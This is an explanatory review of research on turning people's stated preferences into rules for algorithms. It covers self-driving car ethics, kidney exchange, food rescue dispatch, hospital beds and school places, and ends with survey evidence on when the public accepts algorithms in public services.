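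People can also influence the result without lying in a survey. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers attempts to change the society whose values the machine will follow, with fertility policy and genocide as extreme examples. He recommends using ethics to distinguish good manipulation from bad, and governance to promote the good kind and counter the bad. He also suggests that designers might do better to base an AI's ethics on something other than society's combined views.

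### Medians, lotteries and discussion

Feffer and colleagues discuss several alternatives to averaging. The simplest is to take the median of each weight separately. If five people weight youth at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 5, the average is 1.12 but the median is 0.2, and the last person cannot raise the median by claiming 50. No individual can gain by lying about their weights, although a group acting together still might. Conitzer and colleagues also studied rules of this kind for exchange rates between social harms.

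A median, however, gives even less to a minority with different weights. In the two-group example, 70 percent of people report the majority's weight on every feature, so the median is always the majority's weight and the minority loses every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Medians can also discard what everybody cares about. If three equally large groups each care about only one feature, and each group's feature is different, then each feature gets a weight of zero from two thirds of people. All three medians are therefore zero, and the car's rule scores every outcome the same.

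Under random dictatorship, the designer draws one person at random and uses that person's weights. A minority of 30 percent has a 30 percent chance of getting its way in any dispute, however much the groups differ. Nobody has a reason to lie, because anyone who lied and was drawn would get a rule based on their own false answer.

The table compares the methods for the 30 percent minority, using the same assumptions.

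| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Averaging, honest answers | Averaging, strategic answers | Median of each weight | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | No equilibrium | 0% | 30% |

The last four columns give the share of disputed cases in which the minority prevails.

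Random dictatorship does best on this measure, but economists have long found it unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn. If the designer draws once for a whole fleet, the minority has a 70 percent chance of losing every dispute. With a new draw for every emergency, two identical crashes could end differently because the cars followed different people's values. The method can also apply extreme views in full. If one person in a hundred would always sacrifice the homeless, averaging would dilute that view, but a new draw each time would apply it in one emergency in a hundred. Some survey participants liked the idea of cars choosing victims at random, which treats the victims equally, but drawing a voter at random may select someone who would not treat them equally.

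Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile deeply conflicting values, and they recommend giving people ways to debate those values. They cite other researchers who argue that discussion and voting can lead to better results than voting alone. But discussion is harder to organise for a million people than for thirty, and Baum warns that groups are prone to groupthink and to favouring their own members. Discussion may also change people's views, so a designer would have to decide whether to count the views they held before or after it.

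### Separate rules for separate regions

Another option is to give each region its own rule. Moral Machine players in different countries had somewhat different preferences, and a Swiss survey that Feffer and colleagues cite also found that preferences there differed from those in other countries. The model in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* would suit this option because its groups can be countries, cultures or regions with shared customs.

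Regional rules help a minority that is concentrated in one place. Suppose a quarter of the population lives in the north, where the 30 percent minority makes up 60 percent of residents, and the rest live in the south, where it makes up 20 percent. The groups are 150 degrees apart, everyone is honest, and disputes are equally common per resident in both regions. With one averaged national rule, the minority wins 12.5 percent of disputes. With two regional rules, it wins about 74 percent of disputes in the north and 6 percent in the south, or 23 percent overall.

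But half of the minority lives in the south, where it now does worse than under the national rule. The north also has a new minority, which makes up 40 percent of residents but gets its way in only about 26 percent of disputes. If the original minority were spread evenly across the country, dividing the country into regions would make no difference.

The result therefore depends on where the borders run. Baum compares this to gerrymandering, in which politicians draw electoral districts to favour their own party. National borders avoid some of that danger because they already exist, but they can be a poor guide to where people's moral views differ. A driver going from France to Germany would also have to accept a different rule at the border. Small regions provide fewer answers, so chance has more influence on their rules.

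Combining the regional rules into a global one requires the designer to decide whether countries or people should count equally, the same decision that the Moral Machine's worldwide figures required. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* gives each country one vote, so a resident of a small country has more influence than a resident of a large one.

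## How have elicited choices been built into systems that allocate scarce goods?

An algorithm that allocates kidneys, donated food or hospital beds needs a rule for choosing between recipients. Several research teams have built such rules from people's answers in choice experiments. The kidney systems have run only in simulation, and the hospital bed study was an online experiment. The food system came closest to real use, because the people who run and use a real charity built it and tried it out.

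### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor who is medically incompatible with them. In a kidney exchange, each of these patients receives a kidney from another patient's donor. Several countries, including the United States and Britain, use algorithms to search for the swaps that produce the most transplants.

Different sets of kidney swaps can produce the same number of transplants. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients each have type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, but its donor gives only one kidney, so one of the patients with type B gets no transplant. The standard algorithm may match either of them, depending on details of the software.

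Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's choices to break such ties. They first asked 100 workers on Mechanical Turk to name four patient traits that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not. Age was the trait most often named as one that ought to count (80 people for, 10 against). Next came health that depends on behaviour, such as diet and drug use (53 to 5), and other health problems unrelated to kidney disease (44 to 9).

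Participants proposed the attributes, but the researchers chose to use only these three traits. More people were for than against considering dependents (18 to 5) and criminal records (9 to 4), but the researchers left these out because far fewer people had mentioned them. The researchers also acknowledge that the instructions gave age as an example, which probably made it more popular.

In a second survey, 289 other workers imagined having one kidney to give to one of two patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had consumed one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. These traits make eight possible patients, and every participant judged all 28 pairs. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the 8,092 answers.

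| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | About 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Yes | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Frequent | Yes | 6.4% | 0.003 |

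Health and drinking habits together could outweigh age. The scores imply that a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank would be chosen over a 30-year-old with both drawbacks about 66 percent of the time (0.070 / (0.070 + 0.036)).

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring the scores. It then searches the solutions that reach this number for the one whose patients have the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues kept the scores from reducing the number of transplants because nobody in the survey had compared different numbers of patients.

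A score of 1 against 0.236 means that people would choose the first patient about 81 percent of the time, not that saving this patient is four times as important. This distinction can matter even when two sets of swaps save the same number of patients. Suppose one set saves the patients in the top and bottom rows of the table, and another saves two patients from the second row. With the fitted scores, the first set has the higher total, 1.003 to 0.472. Freedman and colleagues also tried evenly spaced weights, from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and with these the second set has the higher total, 1.998 to 1.993. In the simulations, however, each kind of patient was matched about equally often with either set of weights, so such cases evidently made little difference overall.

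The simulations covered five years of daily matching and compared the adapted algorithm with the standard one. Both matched about 62 percent of pairs. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about that rate, while the adapted one matched the top-ranked kind nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked kind. Almost all the gains and losses fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Both algorithms usually matched the other pairs.

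Survey participants could not have foreseen that their answers would matter mainly for people with certain blood types, because they had read about kidney waiting lists and a single kidney, not about a kidney exchange. They might have answered differently if they had seen the simulated results first.

The answers also mix values with medical guesses. Someone who ranks a heavy drinker lower may blame the patient for the illness or expect the new kidney to fail sooner. A doctor can correct the second belief, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that whoever sets the priorities should have expert advice, such as on the outlook for a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. They doubt that medical training helps much in judging how much a patient's small children should count.

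A popular trait may still be unacceptable as a criterion. Age was the most popular trait in this survey, and American kidney policy already considers it to some extent, but the German guidelines for self-driving cars prohibit distinctions by age. Freedman and colleagues left race out of the patient descriptions because most participants did not find it acceptable. The algorithm therefore could not learn to use race directly, but the researchers warn that subtler bias could remain. An attribute that participants accept may be more common in one racial group than in another.

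Freedman and colleagues describe their system as a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. A system for real use would need more than two levels for each attribute and input from patients, donors and surgeons. Since each participant in their study judged each pair only once, it would also have to allow for the unstable answers that Boerstler and colleagues found in close kidney cases.

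### One ranking or many?

The adapted algorithm always ranks the eight kinds of patient in the same order, although participants disagreed about the order. Freedman (2020) used the same survey data to represent this disagreement in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*. She fitted a logit model in which each attribute's weight varies from person to person, following a normal distribution.

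Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the algorithm draws a set of weights from the distribution and uses them to rank the patients who could receive that pair's donated kidney. The weights represent a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor. The algorithm still maximises the number of transplants first, so the weights only break ties.

Drawing new weights at random for each donor is close to the random dictatorship described above. In 50 simulated runs, the algorithm with one fixed ranking almost always matched the most popular kind of patient. The algorithm with random draws still favoured popular patients, but less strongly, because it occasionally drew weights that ranked another kind of patient first.

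Freedman judged the algorithms by each matched patient's position in the ranking drawn for that donation, where 1 is best and 8 is worst. The median average rank was 4.06 when the algorithm ignored preferences, 3.66 when it used the fixed ranking and 3.24 when it used random draws. She concludes that the random draws satisfy the population's preferences better.

The comparison favours the new algorithm by design, because success is measured against the same drawn rankings that the algorithm is built to satisfy, while the fixed ranking was made without them. The result shows that the method does what Freedman intended, but not that people would be happier with it. As with random dictatorship, identical cases can end differently, though some people might prefer that to a system where the patients ranked last by the majority nearly always lose. A survey could have people choose between the two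 methods, but this one covered only choices about patients.

### Stakeholders' models vote on food deliveries

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the people involved in 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. These participants had a direct connection to the system being studied, whereas Mechanical Turk workers have no particular connection to a kidney exchange. When a shop or canteen has food to spare, the charity's dispatchers choose an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. A dispatcher could have more than 100 donations to place on a busy day and often chose what was convenient. As a result, 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations.

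The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce this work and distribute food more fairly. But sending food to the organisations with the greatest need can mean longer drives for volunteers, because many donors are in wealthier areas. The researchers asked stakeholders to settle this trade-off. They began with 23 participants from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, and 15 completed all the individual sessions.

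Each participant built a model of their own views in several stages.

1. *Comparisons.* Participants judged 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients. The pairs varied in travel time, the organisation's size, poverty, income and access to food in its neighbourhood, and how recently and how often it had received donations. Some pairs also varied in the type of food. A random-utility model turned the answers into weights.
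2. *Explicit rules.* Participants then wrote a scoring rule by assigning points to the same factors, and tested it on a few new pairs. If their views had changed, they could answer more comparisons to retrain the first model.
3. *Choice of model.* Participants answered 50 fresh comparisons. The researchers showed them both models as unlabelled graphs, along with the cases where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Participants chose the model that represented them better.

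Ten of the 15 participants chose the model fitted to their comparisons, and five chose the rule they had written. For the 14 participants with published figures, the fitted models predicted an average of 83 percent of the fresh answers and the written rules 78 percent. One participant chose his written rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the fitted model 90 percent. He thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions, and he did not trust his own comparisons. Another participant had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and realised when writing a rule that size should not matter.

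These examples are a reason not to treat people's first choices as their settled preferences. They also show that accuracy is an imperfect measure of success, because a model can predict a person's answers well by reproducing inconsistencies that the person would rather correct.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Participants discussed how many votes each group should have, and all but one wanted the numbers to differ. On average, they gave the staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15 percent of the votes.

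A computer tool then shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations, their Borda scores and how each group ranked them, so the dispatcher can see any disagreement between the groups. The dispatcher makes the final decision.

The researchers connected the tool to the charity's software, piloted it with stakeholders and ran the algorithm on past donations. Lee and colleagues report that the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. The stakeholders also trusted the algorithm and considered it fair. The comparison with the dispatchers relied on historical records, so it could not show whether organisations would accept the food or volunteers would agree to the drives.

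The dispatchers were easy to improve on, because they were overworked and chose what was convenient. Any algorithm that factored in need might have done better, so this comparison cannot show how much the stakeholders' votes contributed. The stakeholders' trust in the system is also hard to interpret, since people who spend hours building a system may like it more than others would.

The people who eat the food did not take part; staff of the recipient organisations represented them. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally do not know how food rescue works, and that the charity did not have their contact details for privacy reasons. Almost all the participants were white, which the researchers attribute to recruiting volunteers from a largely white group. They planned to recruit more people from minorities.

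A later system for a similar problem did not use votes. In *Automating Food Drop*, Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma (2024) describe a platform, in use since April 2024, that matches truckloads of rejected food with food banks in Indiana. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI. The platform finds the food bank closest to the driver's starting point and the one closest to the destination, and chooses whichever has received less food per person served. If a food bank declines, the platform tries another, and a human takes over after five refusals.

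This rule never makes a driver travel more than three times as far as the shortest route that passes a food bank. Mertzanidis and colleagues proved that no rule with a lower limit can guarantee meaningful fairness between the people the food banks serve. In simulations for Indiana, the average detour was only 12 percent. They also chose the rule because it is simple to describe and implement.

The proof shows which guarantees a charity can make together, but not which ones it should make. Someone still had to decide that food per person is the right measure of fairness and that an occasional long detour is acceptable. Lee and colleagues asked stakeholders to make this kind of decision. The Indiana team made it themselves when they designed the system, so a driver or food bank can check the rule without knowing anything about voting.

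### Choosing the next question about hospital beds

Participants in the kidney survey could judge all 28 pairs of patients. Johnston and colleagues had 25 policies for allocating critical care beds to COVID-19 patients, which make 300 pairs, so they needed a way to learn a person's preferences from fewer questions.

The researchers generated the policies at random. Each policy gives patients a score based on their age and how long they have waited, and the patients with the highest scores get the beds. The researchers used British data from April to July 2020 to simulate each policy's effects. Participants then saw 14 figures per policy: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, and the chances of surviving and of getting a bed in each of six age groups. Because these outcomes came from a simulation, participants never had to judge a combination that no policy could achieve, as they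 might in an ordinary conjoint experiment.

The method keeps track of all the weights that are compatible with a person's answers so far. At any point, it can recommend the policy with the best guaranteed utility, meaning its utility under the least favourable of those weights. To choose a question, it works out what it could guarantee after each possible answer and picks the question whose worst answer still leaves the highest guarantee:

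max over questions, min over answers, max over policies, min over weights, of utility

A made-up example has three policies that differ in efficiency and fairness. Policy A scores 0.9 on efficiency and 0.1 on fairness, B scores 0.6 and 0.5, and C scores 0.1 and 0.9. If w is the weight on efficiency and 1 − w the weight on fairness, the utilities are

- A: 0.1 + 0.8w
- B: 0.5 + 0.1w
- C: 0.9 − 0.8w

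Before the person answers any questions, w could be anything from 0 to 1. B is the safest recommendation because its utility is at least 0.5, while A and C could each fall to 0.1. Now suppose the person answers one question, whether they prefer B or C, and that they make no slip and are not indifferent. If they prefer B, w must be above 0.44 and B's utility is at least 0.54, and if they prefer C, w must be below 0.44 and C's utility is at least 0.54.

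| Question | Guarantee after the first answer | Guarantee after the second answer | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 0.56 (prefers A) | 0.50 (prefers B) | 0.50 |
| A or C? | 0.55 (prefers A) | 0.50 (prefers C) | 0.50 |
| B or C? | 0.54 (prefers B) | 0.54 (prefers C) | 0.54 |

The method asks about B and C because either answer improves the guarantee. The question about A and B could lead to a slightly better result, but it could also not improve the guarantee at all. The real method also allows for a certain total amount of inconsistency in the answers.

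To test the method, Johnston and colleagues recruited 250 Mechanical Turk workers and kept 193 after removing repeat attempts and careless answers. Each participant answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random, in either order, with three unrelated puzzles between the two sets. The computer recommended a policy from each set of answers, and participants said at the end which recommendation they preferred. The researchers had worked out the next question for every possible series of answers beforehand, so the method's questions appeared as quickly as the random ones.

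In the last question, 155 participants preferred one policy over the other. The study reports a difference of 33 people, which implies that 94 chose the policy based on the method's questions and 61 chose the one based on random questions. The study calls this a 21 percent improvement, which is the 33-person difference as a share of the 155. The other 38 participants were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. About half of all participants therefore preferred the method's recommendation, and about a third preferred the one based on random questions. The average guaranteed utility was 0.60 with the method and 0.52 with random questions.

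This is good evidence that the method learns more from ten questions than random selection does, since each participant served as their own comparison. It doesn't show that participants received their favourite policy, because they compared only two recommendations at the end. They also worked quickly, averaging 6.5 minutes in total, or less than 19 seconds for each of the 21 comparisons, most of which involved 28 figures.

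Johnston and colleagues also found that 128 of the 193 participants gave a series of answers that nobody else gave. They take this as a sign that preferences differ and that a single policy would not suit everyone, but slips in answering would alone produce much of this variety. Two people with identical preferences who each gave their usual answer 86 percent of the time would match on all ten two-way questions only about 6 percent of the time.

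The researchers ran the experiment online rather than in a hospital. About half of the participants worked in healthcare, and the researchers regard healthcare professionals as the proper users. They suggest treating a recommended policy as a starting point to refine, because people may trust a computer's advice too readily. The method makes a separate recommendation to each person, so a hospital would also have to combine the views of its staff.

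Here too, the designers' choice of attributes limited which policies people could choose. Age was the only patient characteristic because the researchers lacked data on outcomes by other traits, such as race. Someone who thought beds should go to the sickest patients could not choose a policy based on severity of illness.

### When people reject every option

*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (Robertson and Salehi, 2020) examines this problem in San Francisco's system for assigning public school places. From 2011, families ranked the schools they wanted, and an algorithm assigned places using these rankings, certain priorities and a lottery. The district hoped for diverse classrooms and fair access to good schools, but segregation worsened, so its board voted in 2018 to redesign the system.

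The rankings reflected more than what each family valued. Parents could choose among 72 elementary schools and visiting them took time, so they relied heavily on other parents' advice. White, well-off parents told Robertson and Salehi that their peers strongly preferred a few schools considered the best, which often had more white, well-off pupils. Families without a car had fewer realistic options because many schools had no bus route. The African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in poorer neighbourhoods so that children would not have to leave them, but families could not express that demand by ranking existing schools.

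Robertson and Salehi point out that the schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had received a place at their family's first choice. A better matching algorithm would therefore not have solved the segregation problem.

Parents rank schools for their own children, while participants in the kidney and hospital surveys judge what should happen to strangers. Self-interest and unequal access to information therefore distort school rankings more. But the objection to a fixed list of options applies to both the rankings and the surveys. A participant who thinks the real problem is a shortage of donors or beds can only say who should go without. Adding an option to flip a coin between two patients does not solve this, because it lets participants express indecision but not a demand for more kidneys.

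Robertson and Salehi would still collect preferences, which they think can build trust when stakeholders have roughly equal power and resources. They cite WeBuildAI in support. For schools, they suggest that families weigh factors such as distance or language programmes, help decide which groups have priority, and discuss what the system should achieve. They would also like families to have tools like the simulations that persuaded San Francisco's policymakers in 2014 not to give local pupils priority over those from underserved neighbourhoods.

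On this view, answering a survey is only a small part of participating in a system's design. Feffer, Skirpan and colleagues (2023), in *From Preference Elicitation to Participatory ML*, reviewed the literature on moving from surveys to participation. They propose ten dimensions for evaluating how people without technical training take part. The cases above show why such distinctions are needed. Both projects built people's choices into an algorithm, but only the charity's gave participants a say in how the algorithm would use those choices. The workers who compared kidney patients spent about seven minutes on the task and earned a dollar. The charity's stakeholders met the researchers repeatedly over a year, revised their models and decided how many votes each group should have.

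Longer involvement has its own difficulties. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) notes that evidence of equitable partnerships in participatory machine learning is limited, and that critics speak of "participation-washing". *The Right to AI* (2025) cites WeBuildAI as evidence that participation can align an algorithm with local values, but warns that people tire of repeated consultations that lead to no tangible result. A charity or hospital that asks people to train an algorithm should therefore be able to tell them beforehand how it will use the result.

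## When do people accept algorithms that decide in public services?

In the kidney and food surveys, people chose who should receive something. Researchers who study public services usually ask about the decision-maker instead. Their respondents compare officials, algorithms or mixtures of the two, described by features such as accuracy, cost, human involvement, openness, bias and the right to appeal. Respondents judge the procedure without learning who would, for example, get a visa. A person can accept a procedure in general and still object to what it decides.

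### Two ways to process a visa

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 people in the United Kingdom in December 2019, using an online panel that resembled the population. Everyone judged five pairs of systems that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, might use to decide on work visas. They then judged five pairs of systems for local parking permits. Some read that officials had little discretion over these permits, which depended on where people lived. Others read that officials had a lot, because the permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. One visa question looked like this:

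| | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to government per application | £10 | £100 |
| Appeal | Possible | Possible |
| Developer of the algorithm | Home Office | University researchers |
| Share of the decision made by the algorithm | 100% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 99% | 80% |
| Details of the algorithm | Available on request | Not public |

This pair is easy to choose between because Process 1 is cheaper, more accurate and more open. Other random combinations involve trade-offs, such as a system that is accurate but expensive. The AMCEs summarise the choices across all the pairs. Each AMCE is the average change in the probability that people choose a system when one feature changes.

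| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 80% to 99% | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| Cost from £10 to £100 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Cost from £10 to £1,000 | −0.20 | | |
| No appeal | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Details of the algorithm withheld | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Private developer instead of government | −0.05 | | |
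| Personal data not kept or shared | | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Human share of the decision from none to 25% | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Human share from none to 50% | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Human share from none to 75% | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Accuracy and cost mattered most, but people still often chose the less accurate visa system. The three accuracy levels (80, 90 and 99 percent) appeared about equally often, so the AMCEs imply that systems with 80 percent accuracy won about 41 percent of their comparisons and systems with 99 percent accuracy won about 59 percent. Out of 10,000 applications, a system with 80 percent accuracy would get 2,000 wrong, while one with 99 percent accuracy would get 100 wrong. Either respondents accepted many errors when they liked the other features, or they gave little attention to the accuracy figure.

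Human involvement had only small effects in the study by Horvath and colleagues, who had expected it to matter a good deal. It also rarely made up for a system's other faults. They conclude that when officials have much discretion over parking permits, people want to limit the human share to 25 percent. The evidence is weak, since the effect of 0.04 is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

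The wording may have hidden a stronger preference for human involvement. An administrator "processes the application" in every version, and a person never makes the whole decision. It is also hard to imagine an algorithm making 75 percent of a decision. The algorithm's accuracy mattered about as much when it made a quarter of the decision as when it made all of it. Accuracy would have mattered less at the lower share if respondents had used that share to work out how many errors to expect, so they seem to have treated each row of the table as a separate point for or against the system. An appeal is a more familiar safeguard, and it had at least twice the effect of any human share in the table.

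### Accuracy against explanation

Engineers can sometimes make an algorithm more accurate only by making it harder to explain. Two conjoint experiments seem to show opposite preferences about this trade-off.

König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, ran two studies with more than 3,000 Germans in total. Respondents chose one of two algorithms or no algorithm. In the first study, the algorithms predicted burglaries so that the police could send patrols to the right areas. They differed in whether they correctly anticipated 5, 10 or 15 percent of burglaries and whether they cost each household €6, €12 or €18 a year. They also differed in whether their workings were known only to the software company, known to the police as well, or open to thorough testing by independent experts. Finally,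 stakeholders either had no part in the design, gave their opinions or had to consent to the algorithm's use.

People liked transparency and stakeholder involvement, but did not distinguish between weak and strong forms of either. They valued letting the police see how the algorithm worked about as much as anticipating another 4.5 percent of burglaries. They preferred even a secret algorithm to none if it anticipated 10 percent of burglaries at the lowest cost. König and colleagues conclude that people will trade away transparency for small gains in effectiveness. Calling the gains small is debatable, since going from 5 to 10 percent doubles the number of burglaries the police can anticipate.

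The exchange rate may also depend on the range of figures respondents saw. The second study, with 2,661 people, added an algorithm that predicts skin cancer. For each service, some people saw detection rates of 5 to 15 percent and others saw 85 to 95 percent. Transparency was worth about 4 percentage points in the low range and more than 6 in the high one. People who saw the low rates were no more likely to reject the algorithms, even though a test that misses nine in ten cancers is nearly useless. Respondents evidently compared the figures with one another rather than with an independent standard of good performance. If the rates had been 5, 25 and 45 percent, transparency might have appeared to be worth far more than 4 points.

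A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. An algorithm that marked every street as dangerous would anticipate every burglary, but its predictions would be useless to the police. König and colleagues left out false alarms to keep the task simple, so respondents could not weigh the benefit of preventing burglaries against the burden on residents of wrongly marked areas.

Accuracy hardly seemed to affect which hospital systems people chose in a Danish survey. Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 people from a sample designed to represent Danish adults. Each respondent answered 12 questions by choosing one of three hospital systems or none. The researchers report each attribute's contribution to the choices as a share of the total.

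| Attribute | Best and worst levels | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision, or no explanation | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested for bias or not | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician's decision, or equally good | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis or treatment planning | 3.0% |
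| Severity | Used only for less severe disease, or for severe disease too | 1.5% |

These percentages depend on the gap in utility between each attribute's best and worst levels. On average, the gap was 0.59 units for performance and 7.9 units for all six attributes combined. Suppose the survey had included systems that perform worse than a physician, and people had placed them 2 units below systems that perform as well as one, roughly the difference between a full explanation and none. Performance would then account for 2.59 of 9.9 units, or 26 percent instead of about 7, even though people's preferences among the original levels had not changed. Ploug and colleagues left out such systems because they thought hospitals would be unlikely to adopt them, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have raised the weight of performance.

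The preference for explanation is still strong within the range the survey covered. If the logit formula is applied to the average weights, about 80 percent of people would choose a system that performs as well as a physician and is as easy to explain over one that performs significantly better but offers no explanation. The survey's introduction may have encouraged this preference, because respondents read there that AI systems sometimes make errors or treat patients unfairly and can be hard to explain.

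In the first of seven studies in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022), 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI, even if accurate, could explain its decisions in each of 20 applications. They rated explanations most important for parole decisions and least important for organising pictures. In samples that resembled the American and British populations, the average rating across the applications was about 3.7 out of 5. In another of the studies, explanations mattered more to participants when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines.

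The researchers then had people set a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In a sample of 1,344 Americans, people favored accuracy on average. They leaned further that way when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, the same conditions in which they had rated explanation as more important. The two results are compatible, because someone can care more about both features when a decision matters more.

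The preference for accuracy on the slider was modest. In the published statistics, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so answers varied widely around it. The stakes also had a tiny effect when each person saw only one level. Nussberger and colleagues warn that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes may have made it more attractive.

The four studies offered different amounts of accuracy and meant different things by openness, which accounts for much of their apparent disagreement.

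| Study | Range of performance | Meaning of openness | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues | 80 to 99% of decisions correct | Details available on request | Accuracy |
| König and colleagues | 5 to 15% or 85 to 95% of cases detected | The organisation or independent experts can inspect the algorithm | Accuracy |
| Ploug and colleagues | As good as a physician, or better | An explanation like a physician's | Explanation |
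| Nussberger and colleagues | Not at all to completely accurate | An explanation in non-technical terms | Accuracy, modestly |

People seem to put explanation first once they know a system is at least as good as a doctor. They more often choose accuracy when a less open system would avoid many errors. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same people both ranges of accuracy.

The differences between services remain after longer discussion. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two British citizens' juries of 18 people each, which spent five days considering AI systems that make decisions. The jurors favoured accuracy in health care, but thought explanation at least as important in other services. One of their reasons was that an explanation helps people learn and improve their prospects. This matters more to someone who has been turned down than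 to a patient, who mainly needs the right diagnosis.

The review *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that 86 to 92 percent of the jurors preferred accuracy in the health scenarios. It contrasts this with conjoint surveys of dermatology patients, in which explanation had a weight of 26.6 percent and diagnostic accuracy 20.6 percent. Patients who had used AI before gave explanation even more weight relative to accuracy. These weights do not contradict the jurors' votes, because they depend on the levels of each attribute that a survey offers. The juries show what people think after learning about the subject, but 36 jurors are too few to give a reliable percentage for the public.

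### What people want a human to do

Respondents in Britain gave human involvement little weight, while respondents in Denmark cared most about the physician's responsibility. Involvement and responsibility are different, because a physician can be responsible for a diagnosis that a machine produced, and an official can handle most of an application without being answerable for the result. The Danish survey also offered a starker contrast, since at one extreme the system itself was responsible. It is unclear what that would mean for a patient who wanted to complain or claim compensation.

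People often accept an algorithm's advice. In *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018) ran experiments on forecasts of political events and reoffending. Participants trusted algorithms more than other sources of advice, even when they knew little about the algorithm or read that humans were just as good. A conjoint experiment in the same project found that several features that worry scholars mattered little to the public. König and colleagues report that the version published in 2022 shows that large datasets and a developer's reputation increase trust, and that people also care about having a human in the loop.

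In three British studies, *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* found that people wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts, and preferred it to advise them rather than decide by itself. *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, an American conjoint experiment with 1,213 adults, varied nine features of proposals for government algorithms. People were more accepting of proposals that gave those affected notice, an explanation and a hearing, and that involved a human in the decision. These safeguards give those affected a chance to respond, which they may not get if a human only shares the work with the algorithm.

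Some people may want a human only because they expect humans to make fewer mistakes. *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers* tested this by having Americans choose between decision-makers with stated error rates. In one scenario, the decision-makers chose whether to release defendants before trial. Each decision-maker's profile gave the crime rate among those released and the false positive rates for white and minority defendants, meaning how often the decision-maker wrongly treated people as a risk. In another, they approved or rejected bank loans.

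On average, respondents preferred humans even when the stated performance was the same. But this preference came from a subset who expected humans to do better in the real world. A similar group expected algorithms to do better and preferred them. Both groups may have doubted the stated figures, or preferred the kind of decision-maker they already trusted. Either way, stating equal error rates did not cancel out people's earlier beliefs. Respondents cared about the same measures of performance for humans and algorithms, so they disagreed mostly about who would perform better, not about what good performance means.

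The reason people prefer human decision-makers matters for how a government responds. Evidence that an algorithm is accurate might persuade people who expect humans to make fewer errors. It would not satisfy people who want an official to hear their case and answer for the decision. Having an official approve whatever the algorithm recommends would not satisfy either group.

### Which decisions, and for whom?

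Support also depends on what the government will do with the result. In a series of American survey experiments, Raviv (2025, *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*) found that people accept algorithms more readily in decisions meant to assist. In an American field experiment preregistered as *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), workers on Mechanical Turk generally opposed letting algorithms replace human decision-makers. They were especially wary of using algorithms to impose sanctions, and more open to using them for decisions that help whole communities, such as where to put street lighting.

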